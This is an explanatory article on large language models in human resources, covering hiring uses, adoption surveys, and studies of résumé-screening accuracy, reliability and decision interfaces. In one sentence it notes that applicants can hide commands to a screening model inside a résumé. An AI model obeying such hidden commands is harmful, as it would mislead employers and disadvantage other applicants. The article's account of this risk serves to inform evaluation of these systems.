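# Large language models in human resources: limits of accuracy, interpretability and interaction design

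## What language models do in human resources

Human resources (HR) is the part of an organisation that recruits people, arranges their pay and training, reviews their work and keeps their records. Much of this work involves reading and writing documents such as job advertisements, résumés, interview notes and appraisals. Since about 2023, employers and software vendors have been using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for parts of it. The uses range from minor ones, such as tidying an advertisement, to helping to decide who gets a job.

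Developers make an LLM by training a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, then training it to follow instructions. The model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. In hiring, the prompt typically contains the job description, one applicant's résumé and an instruction such as "rate this applicant's suitability from 0 to 100". The model answers from patterns in its training text and from the prompt, without being given a worked-out theory of what makes a good employee. A different prompt can therefore produce a different answer about the same person.

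### From the vacancy to the offer

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built a set of test résumés around a vacancy for a backend engineer, someone who builds the parts of an app that run on the company's servers. The job requires experience with REST APIs (web interfaces through which programs exchange data), SQL (the language for querying databases) and automated testing (code that checks other code). Experience with Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, is preferred. They made the test résumés by deleting the evidence for a required skill or adding evidence for a preferred one.

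Hiring starts with the job advertisement, which a language model can draft in full from a recruiter's notes. This use is already common. *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources* (Otani, Bhutani and Hruschka, 2024) reports that more than 750,000 employers on the job site Indeed had used its automated writer for about two million postings by July 2024. If a draft moves a skill such as Docker from the "preferred" list to the "required" list, every later step will exclude people the employer would gladly have considered.

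Applications then arrive in an applicant tracking system, a database that recruiters use to store them and move them from stage to stage. Software parses each résumé, turning a PDF into fields such as employer, dates and skills. LLMs handle many layouts and languages well enough to be attractive for this task. But in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that correctly formatted output can still have the wrong content. They recommend that a parser link each claim to the passage that supports it and mark it as supported, contradicted or unknown. Without the "unknown" label, an applicant whose résumé doesn't mention SQL would look the same as one who has never used it.

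A small firm can review all sixty of its applicants, but a job platform or a large employer with an archive of past applicants has too many to review. It first runs a search to retrieve a pool of plausible candidates, then filters out those who fail a fixed condition such as location or the right to work, and then ranks the rest. Later steps cannot recover candidates lost in earlier ones. If 100 people in the archive meet the requirements for a backend job and the search retrieves 70 of them, even a perfect ranking model can shortlist at most those 70, and testing the ranking step alone will not show that 30 are missing.

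LLMs influence who gets a job most directly when they score and rank applicants. A model may give one résumé a score, a grade or a recommendation to shortlist. It may also compare two applicants or rank a whole list, and it can write a paragraph of reasons for the result. Recruiters usually see the result before the résumé, and they may not open the résumé at all.

At the interview stage, models write questions, summarise transcripts and, increasingly, conduct the interview themselves by voice or text. In the largest field experiment that Zhao and Wei describe, with more than 70,000 applications to one recruitment firm, an AI interviewer spoke to applicants, but human recruiters still evaluated them. Models also schedule meetings, answer applicants' questions and draft offer and rejection messages.

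Some newer systems combine these steps. A recruiting agent is a model that can use tools and choose its own next step. It may ask the hiring manager what "backend experience" means, search a database and the open web, compare candidates against the requirements and draft a message to the best of them. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on recruitment AI in detail and found none establishing that a system can safely make the final employment decision by itself.

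### After the contract

Employers also use language models after hiring. Otani and colleagues list the main tasks at this stage as setting the requirements of roles, evaluating performance, improving how teams work and keeping the workplace in good order. An HR chatbot may answer a new engineer's question about parental leave. A manager may give a model a year of notes and ask it to draft a performance review, or ask it to condense six colleagues' comments into a page.

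Employers also practise workforce analytics, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2023) describes as the use of data science on employee records to inform management decisions. The records include appraisals, promotions, departures and training histories, and in some firms email and chat messages. Most of the methods predate LLMs. The survey dates computerised HR records to the 1970s and the turn to predictive methods, such as estimating who is likely to resign, to around 2010. LLMs add the ability to analyse free text, such as exit interviews and survey comments, and to answer managers' questions in ordinary language, though they may answer even when the data cannot support an answer.

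### What came before

Employers screened applicants with software long before LLMs, and the older methods fail differently. The simplest is a keyword filter, such as "show only résumés that contain SQL and REST". Anyone can inspect the rule, and it gives the same result every time, but it is brittle. A whole-word search for "SQL" misses an applicant who writes only that she "designed PostgreSQL tables", even though PostgreSQL uses SQL.

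Next, engineers trained matching models on a platform's history of clicks, applications and hires to predict which pairings of person and job would lead to a click, an application or a hire. Such a model can learn that PostgreSQL and SQL are related, but the behaviour it learns from is ambiguous. Zhao and Wei point out that a missing application may mean that the person never saw the job, was not interested, expected a rejection or was unsuited to it. A model trained on past hires also learns the preferences of the people who made those hires.

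An LLM can assess applicants without any hiring history from the employer. A recruiter can write down the requirements for a new job and get verdicts with reasons within minutes. This large practical gain is probably why the technology spread so quickly. However, an LLM's verdicts are less stable than those of a keyword rule because they can shift with the wording of the instruction. The reasons it gives may also have little to do with what produced the verdict. Finally, the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé as the same kind of text, so an applicant can hide a command to the model inside a résumé.

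LLMs have not replaced older screening methods. Large systems still use keyword search and fixed filters to narrow the applicant pool, and smaller trained models to rank applicants at high volume. They reserve LLMs, which are slower and more expensive, for short lists or data preparation. A rejection attributed to AI may therefore have come from a keyword rule written twenty years ago.

### How many employers use them

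Estimates of adoption differ several-fold, mostly because the surveys ask different people about different things. The most useful figures on HR come from SHRM, the American professional association for HR staff. In *The State of AI in HR 2026*, based on a survey in December 2025, 39% of respondents said that their HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported its use in recruiting, the most common area. 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. At a forum in March, SHRM (2026) added that seven of the ten most common uses were in recruiting, including résumé screening, writing job postings and matching candidates. SHRM surveyed its own panel and did not weight the answers to represent employers in general. The report also gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Because "AI" covers older résumé parsers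 as well as LLMs, the 39% may include HR departments that do not use a language model.

Official statistics have better samples but cover AI use across the whole business, not just in HR. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms adopt more. HR is one of the 15 functions in the survey (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), and 57% of the adopters in the same study used AI in three functions or fewer, so a firm that uses AI somewhere may well not use it in HR. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some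 form of AI and 18% used large language models, for any purpose. It also noted that surveys of senior executives have produced figures above 70% for both countries. In such surveys, an executive who knows of one AI tool anywhere in the company will answer yes.

Vendors report the highest rates of AI use in hiring. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software. The poll found that 52% of employers were already introducing structured AI interviews. Greenhouse has an interest in that number, and it polled recruiters and hiring managers rather than a sample of employers. The same caution applies to Resume Genius, a company that sells help with résumés. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (CPA Practice Advisor) reports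 the company's finding that nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI in recruitment, though only 6% say that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

That 6% is far below a figure in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a news item from an accountants' association. It cites an unnamed "national survey" in which 65% of hiring managers say AI rejects applicants before a human has reviewed them. The item gives neither the questionnaire nor the pollster's name, so the figure is hearsay. The two figures may still be compatible. In the Resume Genius survey, a further 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and a manager could easily describe such a rule as automatic rejection. Neither figure shows how often an LLM, as opposed to a fixed rule, rejects applicants without human review.

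The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates existing staff. About 90% of those in the United States said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Evaluation tools were rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries. Many of the tools counted, such as shared scheduling programs, involve no AI. The survey therefore shows how widely firms use management software to which vendors could add a language model, but provides little evidence of how many of these tools have one now.

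### What to judge

How well a language model screens job applicants depends on how the employer sets it up. Employers use a screener, which consists of the model, a prompt, an output format and the rules that turn the output into a decision. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system. For a backend vacancy, they gave MiniMax-M3, a model that anyone can download, a résumé that met the requirements and a version with the evidence for all three required skills removed. The average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they instead asked the same model to answer "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time. With the same model, an employer using scores and a cut-off of 65 would have rejected the weaker applicant, while an employer asking for a yes or no would have invited her to interview.

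Public discussion often fails to distinguish general-purpose models from products built for hiring. Some recruiters paste résumés into a chatbot with a prompt of their own. Others buy a hiring product, which may contain a general-purpose model but adds the vendor's prompts, filters, scoring rules and screens. Much of the experimental evidence concerns general-purpose models, because researchers can test them freely but can seldom examine the components of a commercial product. If a model shows bias under a researcher's prompt, that is a reason to test the products that contain it, but neither that result nor a vendor's assurance establishes whether those products are biased. Employers do not always know which kind of tool they have, and a recruiter may use one to screen applicants even if the HR department has not officially adopted any. The ONS found that free-to-use software was among the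 most common routes to AI in several industries, and 55% of British workers said they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses that reported using it.

An employer considering a screener for the backend job has to settle whether its verdicts are right, whether anyone can tell why it gave them, and whether the people involved can use and correct them. The screener should advance the people who can do the work, whatever their names, and evidence for this ranges from agreement with experts to later performance in the job. If the system turns down an applicant "for lack of SQL", someone should be able to establish whether SQL affected the decision. A recruiter has to notice when a score is wrong and have the time and authority to overrule it, and an applicant whose résumé the parser garbled needs some way to say so. A screener may succeed in one of these respects and fail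 in another, for example by ranking applicants well but giving misleading reasons, or by giving accurate reasons that the recruiter never reads. All three also matter legally, and the European Union's AI Act lists recruitment and the evaluation of workers among its high-risk uses.

### The human comparison

The alternative to screening applicants with a language model is to have people do it, and people are not neutral. The best evidence comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in a name or another irrelevant detail and count the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned names to nearly 5,000 résumés and sent them in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans received callbacks 9.65%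 of the time, a rate about 50% higher than the 6.45% for names common among Black Americans.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, sending some 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. These experiments measured whole hiring processes, which may already have included software, so they show how employers behaved before LLM screeners became common more than they show unaided human judgment.

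People are inconsistent as well as biased. Two recruiters can disagree about the same résumé, often because nobody has specified what the job requires. Overruling a formal procedure does not reliably improve decisions either. Roy and colleagues cite research that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter stays in the job. Recruiters' opinions are therefore an unreliable standard for evaluating a screening model. A model that agrees with them perfectly also reproduces their mistakes, and a disagreement alone does not show whether the model or the recruiter is wrong.

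## Can a model tell which candidate is better qualified?

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a screener gives an applicant for the backend job 72 out of 100. The score may be good evidence that she meets the stated requirements but poor evidence that she will write reliable code. To check either conclusion, a researcher needs a standard that does not come from the screener. Studies of résumé screening have mostly used the ratings of human readers, the employer's past decisions, or pairs of résumés written so that one candidate is better. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the study used.

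In personnel psychology, "criterion validity" means how well a score relates to an outcome outside the test, such as later job performance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the share of pairs in which a model picks the better of two résumés. "Pairwise accuracy" is a safer name for this measure, because a psychologist could mistake the paper's figure of 0.96 for one model for a near-perfect prediction of job performance, which the study did not measure.

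### Agreement with human raters

Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, used 736 real résumés submitted for 20 openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. Eight students rated them from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications, with four raters per résumé. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rated them on the same scale.

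The students' and the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications, where 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Exact agreement was worse, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which shows how far raters agree beyond chance. Kappa averaged 0.79 among the students, but between the students and the model it was 0.23 for work experience and close to zero for skills and certifications.

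The team's analysis suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's large disagreements with the students came more from differences in scoring convention than from an inability to judge résumés. Scoring convention accounted for 415 of the 595 causes the team recorded. For example, when a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 for meeting the requirement and the model gave a 1. The researchers had not told the model which score was right. When they added step-by-step instructions and an example of a human rating, exact matches on certifications rose from 34 to 122 out of 198 difficult résumés. On work experience, where convention had mattered less, they rose only from 65 to 68. In other cases the model was plainly wrong, as when it called a construction safety certificate irrelevant to a project manager at a construction company.

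A single agreement figure combines all these cases, and it can be no more reliable than the raters. The raters in this study had no professional hiring experience, although their ratings of a sample of 60 résumés came close to those of three industry experts. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) uses no human raters and treats the judgments of several strong GPT models as the correct answers. This is cheap, but it measures how closely one model matches others, and the "correct" answers change with the choice of model.

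### Agreement with past hiring decisions

An employer with good records can check whether a screener favours the people who went on to get interviews or jobs. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, tested this on about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They counted a candidate as successful after, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Match Score, a model that the recruiting software company Eightfold trained on hiring data, reached 0.85.

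All four authors work for Eightfold, and the data came from the company's own bias audit. The result is still plausible, since a model trained on employers' decisions should predict such decisions better than a model without that training. But because Match Score learned from employers' decisions, the result is weak evidence that it finds better workers. And if recruiters saw the scores when they chose whom to interview, the scores influenced the same outcomes that the study used to measure their accuracy.

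Hiring records also cannot show how rejected applicants would have done in the job, however many records are collected. This is called the selective labels problem. If an employer has always turned down self-taught programmers, a screener that also turns them down will match the records very well. Zhao and Wei accordingly treat a gain on a company's private logs as evidence about the task in those logs, not as proof of better hiring. Buyers often get less evidence than that. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments, only one of which had published validation studies.

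### Pairs in which one candidate is better by design

Castleman and colleagues avoid both human ratings and hiring records by constructing the candidates. For a job $j$, let $X_j^+$ be the set of relevant qualifications and let $f(c)$ be everything that is true of candidate $c$, from skills to hobbies. The candidate's relevant qualifications are then $f(c) \cap X_j^+$. The researchers propose two axioms for any valid screener. It should prefer a candidate who has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more:

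$$f(c) \cap X_j^+ \supset f(c') \cap X_j^+ \;\Rightarrow\; c \succ_j c'$$

And it should be indifferent between candidates whose relevant qualifications are the same:

$$f(c) \cap X_j^+ = f(c') \cap X_j^+ \;\Rightarrow\; c \sim_j c'$$

For the backend job, an applicant with REST, SQL, testing and Docker is better qualified than one with only REST, SQL and testing. Two applicants who both have exactly the three required skills are equally qualified, whatever their names. The axioms do not determine who is better qualified when one applicant has Docker but lacks SQL and the other has SQL but lacks Docker, because neither set of skills contains the other. Real shortlists contain many such comparisons. The test therefore covers only comparisons where the answer should be beyond dispute, and passing it is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

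To build the pairs, the researchers collected 186 job descriptions under 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, from postings on Greenhouse. Language models split each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. They made a weaker candidate by removing $k$ required qualifications at random, and a stronger one by adding $k$ preferred ones, where $k$ was 1, 2 or 3. For the equal pairs, they reworded the base résumé and gave the two copies different signals of race and gender, such as names. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of variants, in case a model favours its own prose. The team checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. It also dropped unequal pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters.

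The screener receives two résumés in random order and either picks one or abstains. Write $P_j(c^+, c^-)$ for its verdict on a stronger candidate $c^+$ and a weaker one $c^-$. Over a set $S$ of such pairs,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(c^+,c^-) \in S} \mathbb{1}\big(P_j(c^+,c^-) = c^+\big)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the screener picks the stronger candidate and 0 if it does anything else. An abstention therefore counts as an error. For a set $E$ of equal pairs, abstaining (written $\bot$) is the right answer, and the score is the share of abstentions:

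$$\text{abstention on equals} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(c_A,c_B) \in E} \mathbb{1}\big(P_j(c_A,c_B) = \bot\big)$$

The table gives the results in per cent. Where there is a range, the lower figure is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher for those that Gemini wrote. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Accuracy, 1 differing qualification | 2 differing | 3 differing | Wrong picks as a share of errors | Abstention on equals |
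|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93 | 97–99 | 99 | 7 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 83–90 | 93–98 | 98–99 | 10 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88 | 94–96 | 98 | 6 | 99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82 | 93–97 | 96–99 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84 | 90–96 | 95–99 | 16 | 75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73 | 84–93 | 91–95 | 6 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67 | 74–77 | 73–81 | 65 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59 | 74–90 | 86–97 | 7 | 72 |
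| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50 | 66–77 | 76–88 | 6 | 96 |

When two candidates differ in three qualifications, the best models almost always pick the better one. When they differ in only one, even Claude Sonnet 4 fails to pick the better candidate in 7 to 13% of pairs, and the researchers suspect that such close calls are common for competitive jobs. In most errors, the model abstains when it should have chosen. Llama 3.1 8B, however, picks the weaker candidate in about two thirds of its errors.

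The last column should be read alongside the others, because a screener that always abstained would score 100% on equal pairs and zero on unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B leans that way, while Llama 3.1 8B errs in the other direction, naming a winner in 82% of equal pairs. Performance on equal pairs also depends on the job and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 abstained in 98% of equal pairs for software engineers but 84% for nurse practitioners, and rewording the prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4's abstention rate from 95% to 72%.

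The researchers repeated the test with anonymised résumés that job seekers had posted on Reddit, adding and removing qualifications in the same way. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. It fell from 97 to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 94 to 87% for GPT-5 and from 72 to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Nearly all of the drop came from models abstaining more often. Even these résumés had been reworded, so accuracy on untouched ones could be lower.

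Some of these errors may be reasonable judgments, because the qualification that separates a constructed pair doesn't always make one candidate better. In one published pair, the stronger résumé differs only by a line in its summary about "technical curiosity and passion for staying current with industry trends". Six of nine models abstained, and a sensible recruiter might too, because anyone can write that. In another pair, one candidate lists a computer science degree and the other lists no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The job required a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the second candidate may well have had.

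### What the errors would mean for an employer

At the midpoint of its range in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 would get 900 of 1,000 pairs that differ in one qualification right and 100 wrong. If its errors on these close pairs split as they do overall, about 93 would be abstentions and 7 would be picks of the weaker candidate. A recruiter could still correct the abstentions by reviewing those pairs by hand.

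The two Llama models show that accuracy alone can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B is right in 655 pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in only 470. But the smaller model picks the weaker candidate about 224 times, and the larger one only about 32 times, because it abstains in almost 500 pairs. Llama 3.3 70B is therefore the safer of the two for an employer with enough recruiters to review the pairs it leaves undecided.

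Many hiring systems must choose a candidate, and the models would make more mistakes if they couldn't abstain. If a coin toss replaced each abstention, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the weaker candidate in about 53 pairs instead of 7. Llama 3.3 70B would do so in about 281 instead of 32, almost as many as Llama 3.1 8B, with 285. The coin toss is an assumption, and a model forced to answer may do better or worse than chance on these pairs. When candidates are equally qualified, any forced choice is arbitrary, and a model's choice, unlike a coin toss, could be influenced by their names.

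The employer therefore partly decides whether a model abstains, because the prompt has to offer that option and someone has to deal with the resulting ties. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring bias, includes the instruction "If they are equal in suitability, declare a Tie."

### Newer models

The strongest models in the table date from 2025, and the best available evidence on later ones uses other standards. *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Chinese recruitment tasks. In one task, the model had to judge whether a résumé fit a job. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good matches accepted and the share of bad matches rejected, ranged from 65.6% to 70.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

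That is far below the 90% and more in the table, but the correct answers came from different sources. For 900 of the 1,386 pairs, they were based on satisfaction recorded in real recruitment. For the rest, experts chose them, starting with suggestions from an internal model. Twelve models of differing ability scored within about five points of one another, which may reflect noise in the labels more than a shared limit of the models. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores.

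Two ranking tasks in the same benchmark also suggest that constructed answers make a test easier, though the tasks differ in other respects too. The models scored between 67 and 74 out of 100 when they ranked candidates for a job, with correct answers that came mostly from recorded satisfaction. They scored between 85 and 97 when they ranked jobs for a candidate, with constructed answers. Neither study includes the strongest models available in December 2026, so those models' accuracy on close pairs is still unknown.

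### Errors that arise before the comparison

Castleman and colleagues gave the models clean text, but in practice a résumé usually goes through a parser first. *Beyond Human Labels* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on 2,500 synthetic résumés in 50 layouts and five languages. The researchers asked 24 models, mostly from 2024, to turn each résumé into JSON, a standard format of labelled fields. GPT-4o produced valid JSON for 99% of the résumés. On average, only about 60% of the expected section labels appeared at the right level of the structure, and no model exceeded 63%. The extracted text matched the original much more closely than the structure did, which suggests that the models misplaced text more often than they lost it.

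Some errors may arise before the model reads the résumé. The researchers extracted the text with a simple PDF tool, and such tools can merge lines from both columns of a two-column résumé. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a system that analyses the page layout first.

Misplaced text can change a score. Vaishampayan and colleagues found five résumés that listed certificates under another heading, such as "Education", and GPT-4 Turbo ignored the certificates in all five. In 35 further cases the model misread the job's requirements or the résumé, for example by applying a high-school standard to a job that required a bachelor's degree. In 31 it assumed facts that were not stated. It credited one applicant with Word and Excel skills because he had been a project manager for five years, and human raters gave him a lower score than the model did.

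A model can also misunderstand text that reaches it intact. *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 581 questions of the kind recruiters ask about a résumé and a job description, such as whether the candidate meets the basic educational requirements. Some of the researchers work for Avature, an HR software vendor. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1 against human ones. Llama 3.3 70B did best in English with 0.73, which on the grading scale means correct but missing minor details. It scored 0.47 in German and 0.48 in Chinese, though part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong language, which the grader also checked for. The test covered only open-weight models, the newest from early 2025.

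A more accurate screening model does not correct parsing errors and may increase their effect. If two backend applicants are equally qualified but the parser drops "SQL" from one résumé, a more accurate screener will more reliably rank the other applicant higher. Its stated reason, "no SQL", will accurately describe the text it received, so the recruiter can find the mistake only by opening the PDF.

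A model may also give its verdict in a format that software can't read. In one EHR-Bench task, the software could read only 34% of MiniMax-M3's 872 answers as valid JSON, compared with at least 97% for every other model. An employer whose system treats an unreadable answer as a "no" would reject people the model had recommended.

### Does better reading mean better selection?

A common argument for replacing keyword filters with language models is that a model reads résumés better than a filter does, so it judges qualifications better and therefore selects better people.

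The claim about reading is mostly true, as the PostgreSQL example suggests. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared the two approaches on 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations. Llama 3.1 8B gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. BM25 and TF-IDF, two standard formulas for scoring how well the words of two texts match, did so in 49% and 48%. Five other small models did so in 55 to 64% of pairs, and only one of them clearly beat both formulas.

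The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because Chen and Xiao did not intend the two formulas as serious screening methods. They also tried a simple rule that looked for the required phrases and counted years of experience. It got every pair right, because they had built the résumés from those phrases. A model's advantage over keyword matching depends on how applicants write and how carefully the filter is designed. *Synapse* (2026), a system that matches people with job postings, produced its best rankings by combining keyword matching with a language model's assessment.

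Models are less reliable at judging candidates than at reading résumés. When Chen and Xiao changed only the presentation of the résumés, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 30% of its pairwise decisions, while the keyword formulas reversed 4 to 5%. A difference in a model's scores also may not affect its decisions, as Roy and colleagues found when they asked MiniMax-M3 for a yes or no.

The tests in this section provide no direct evidence for the last step, from judging qualifications to making better hires, because none of them followed anyone into a job. Picking the applicant who meets more of the stated requirements leads to better hires only if the requirements are the right ones. A model that accurately applies a bad list will consistently exclude good people. The argument does support the narrower use of searching the applications that a keyword filter has rejected for people who meet the requirements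 but used different words. An employer can check that directly by having recruiters read the applications that the model recovers.

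## How the form of the question changes the verdict

An employer usually sees one verdict per applicant, from one run of the model with one prompt. Another run, a reworded prompt or a different order of résumés might have produced a different verdict. A model is reliable to the degree that it gives the same verdict on the same evidence when such details change.

Validity requires reliability. If a screener gives the same résumé 60 on Monday and 85 on Tuesday, at least one of the scores is wrong. But a reliable screener can still be invalid, since one that gave every applicant 90 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones.

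*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is consistency across runs with the same prompt and settings, from parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency across prompts that mean the same but use different words. Identical prompts can produce different answers because a model normally picks each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Even at temperature 0, rounding differences and unannounced model updates can change an answer, so a tester still has to repeat the runs.

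Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, measured the test-retest reliability of 13 versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each version scored three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100, under various names, in three separate rounds. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when scores differ much more between résumés than between runs. Ten of the 13 versions reached 0.75, the usual threshold for "good" reliability, but scores still shifted significantly from round to round in 13 of the 39 combinations of version and résumé, in one case by 9.1 points. The choice of version mattered more. Gemini's slower reasoning version rated the weakest résumé nearly 30 points lower than its fast version did, so a recruiter could change an applicant's score considerably by changing a setting in the app.

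The ICC also gives a margin of error for a single score, the standard error of measurement:

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$$

where SD is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. With a spread of 10 points and an ICC of 0.84, the margin is 4 points. A backend applicant who scores 72 could easily get 68 on the next run, and a cutoff of 70 would then decide her case partly by chance.

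High average reliability can hide differences between individual runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a study of exam marking, a DeepSeek model's averaged marks were almost perfectly stable (ICC 0.992), but individual runs gave exactly the same mark only 72% of the time.

Webster's results also show that a screener can be consistent but wrong. The fast version of Grok gave nearly identical scores when it rated the same nameless résumé repeatedly. But for an HR management vacancy, it gave 92 to an HR manager, 92 to a call-centre manager from a bank and 89 to a finance manager.

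### Six ways to ask

The decision interface is the form of judgment that the employer asks the model to give. Roy and colleagues compare six interfaces, each of which leaves a different part of the decision to people.

| Interface | What the model returns | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Shortlist" or "reject" | Whether to accept the recommendation |
| Grade | A category from 1 to 5 | Which grades go forward |
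| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Where to set the cutoff |
| Checklist | "Present", "absent" or "unclear" for each qualification | Whether the entries are right and how much each one counts |
| Comparison of two | The stronger candidate, or a tie | Whether the stronger one is good enough |
| Ranking | An order of several candidates | How many to interview, and whether any are good enough |

When a model answers only yes or no about a candidate, the recruiter can't see how much weight it gave to a missing skill. A checklist leaves that weighting to the employer and lets a recruiter compare each entry with the résumé. Comparisons and rankings only show how candidates measure up against each other, so someone comes first even if nobody in the pool can do the job.

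The interface doesn't determine how much power the model has. A recruiter may have to approve every yes-or-no answer the model gives, while software may act on the model's checklist without anyone reviewing it.

### Testing the interfaces on the same résumés

Roy and colleagues' first study used 14 Indian job descriptions in information technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. The team selected three required and three preferred qualifications, then made seven weaker résumés by removing each combination of the required ones and seven stronger résumés by adding each combination of the preferred ones. This gave 15 résumés per job and 210 in total. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times at temperature 0.

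Fifteen specialists checked a sample of the edits. About 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order, even though the team had highlighted the edited passages. The study's "right" answer is therefore sometimes debatable.

The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the model's average judgment fell after the team removed one or three requirements.

| Model | Yes or no, 1 removed | Grade, 1 removed | Score, 1 removed | Yes or no, 3 removed | Grade, 3 removed | Score, 3 removed |
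|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Overall, scores were the most sensitive to missing qualifications and yes-or-no verdicts were the least. Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no verdicts changed in only two jobs even when all three requirements were missing. The one exception to the advantage of scores was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose grades reflected a single missing requirement in more jobs than its scores did.

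The measure makes scores look somewhat better than they should, because it counts any fall in the average, even half a point. Random variation alone could lower the average score in about half the jobs. The scores fell in at least 11 of 14, so most of the effect is probably real, but the table doesn't show whether the falls were large enough to matter.

When the team added three preferred qualifications to the résumé, scores rose in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in nine for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but yes-or-no verdicts changed in four jobs at most. The baseline résumé already met the requirements, so a model that always shortlisted it could not give a more favourable verdict, which makes the lack of change less of a fault.

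MiniMax-M3 gave the backend résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without the three required skills and rose to 81.2 with the three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted every version in every run. Whether it was wrong to shortlist the weakest version depends on what the employer means by "required". Some employers would reject an applicant without SQL, and others would ask her about it at an interview. If the prompt doesn't specify how to treat a missing required skill, the model in effect decides this for the employer.

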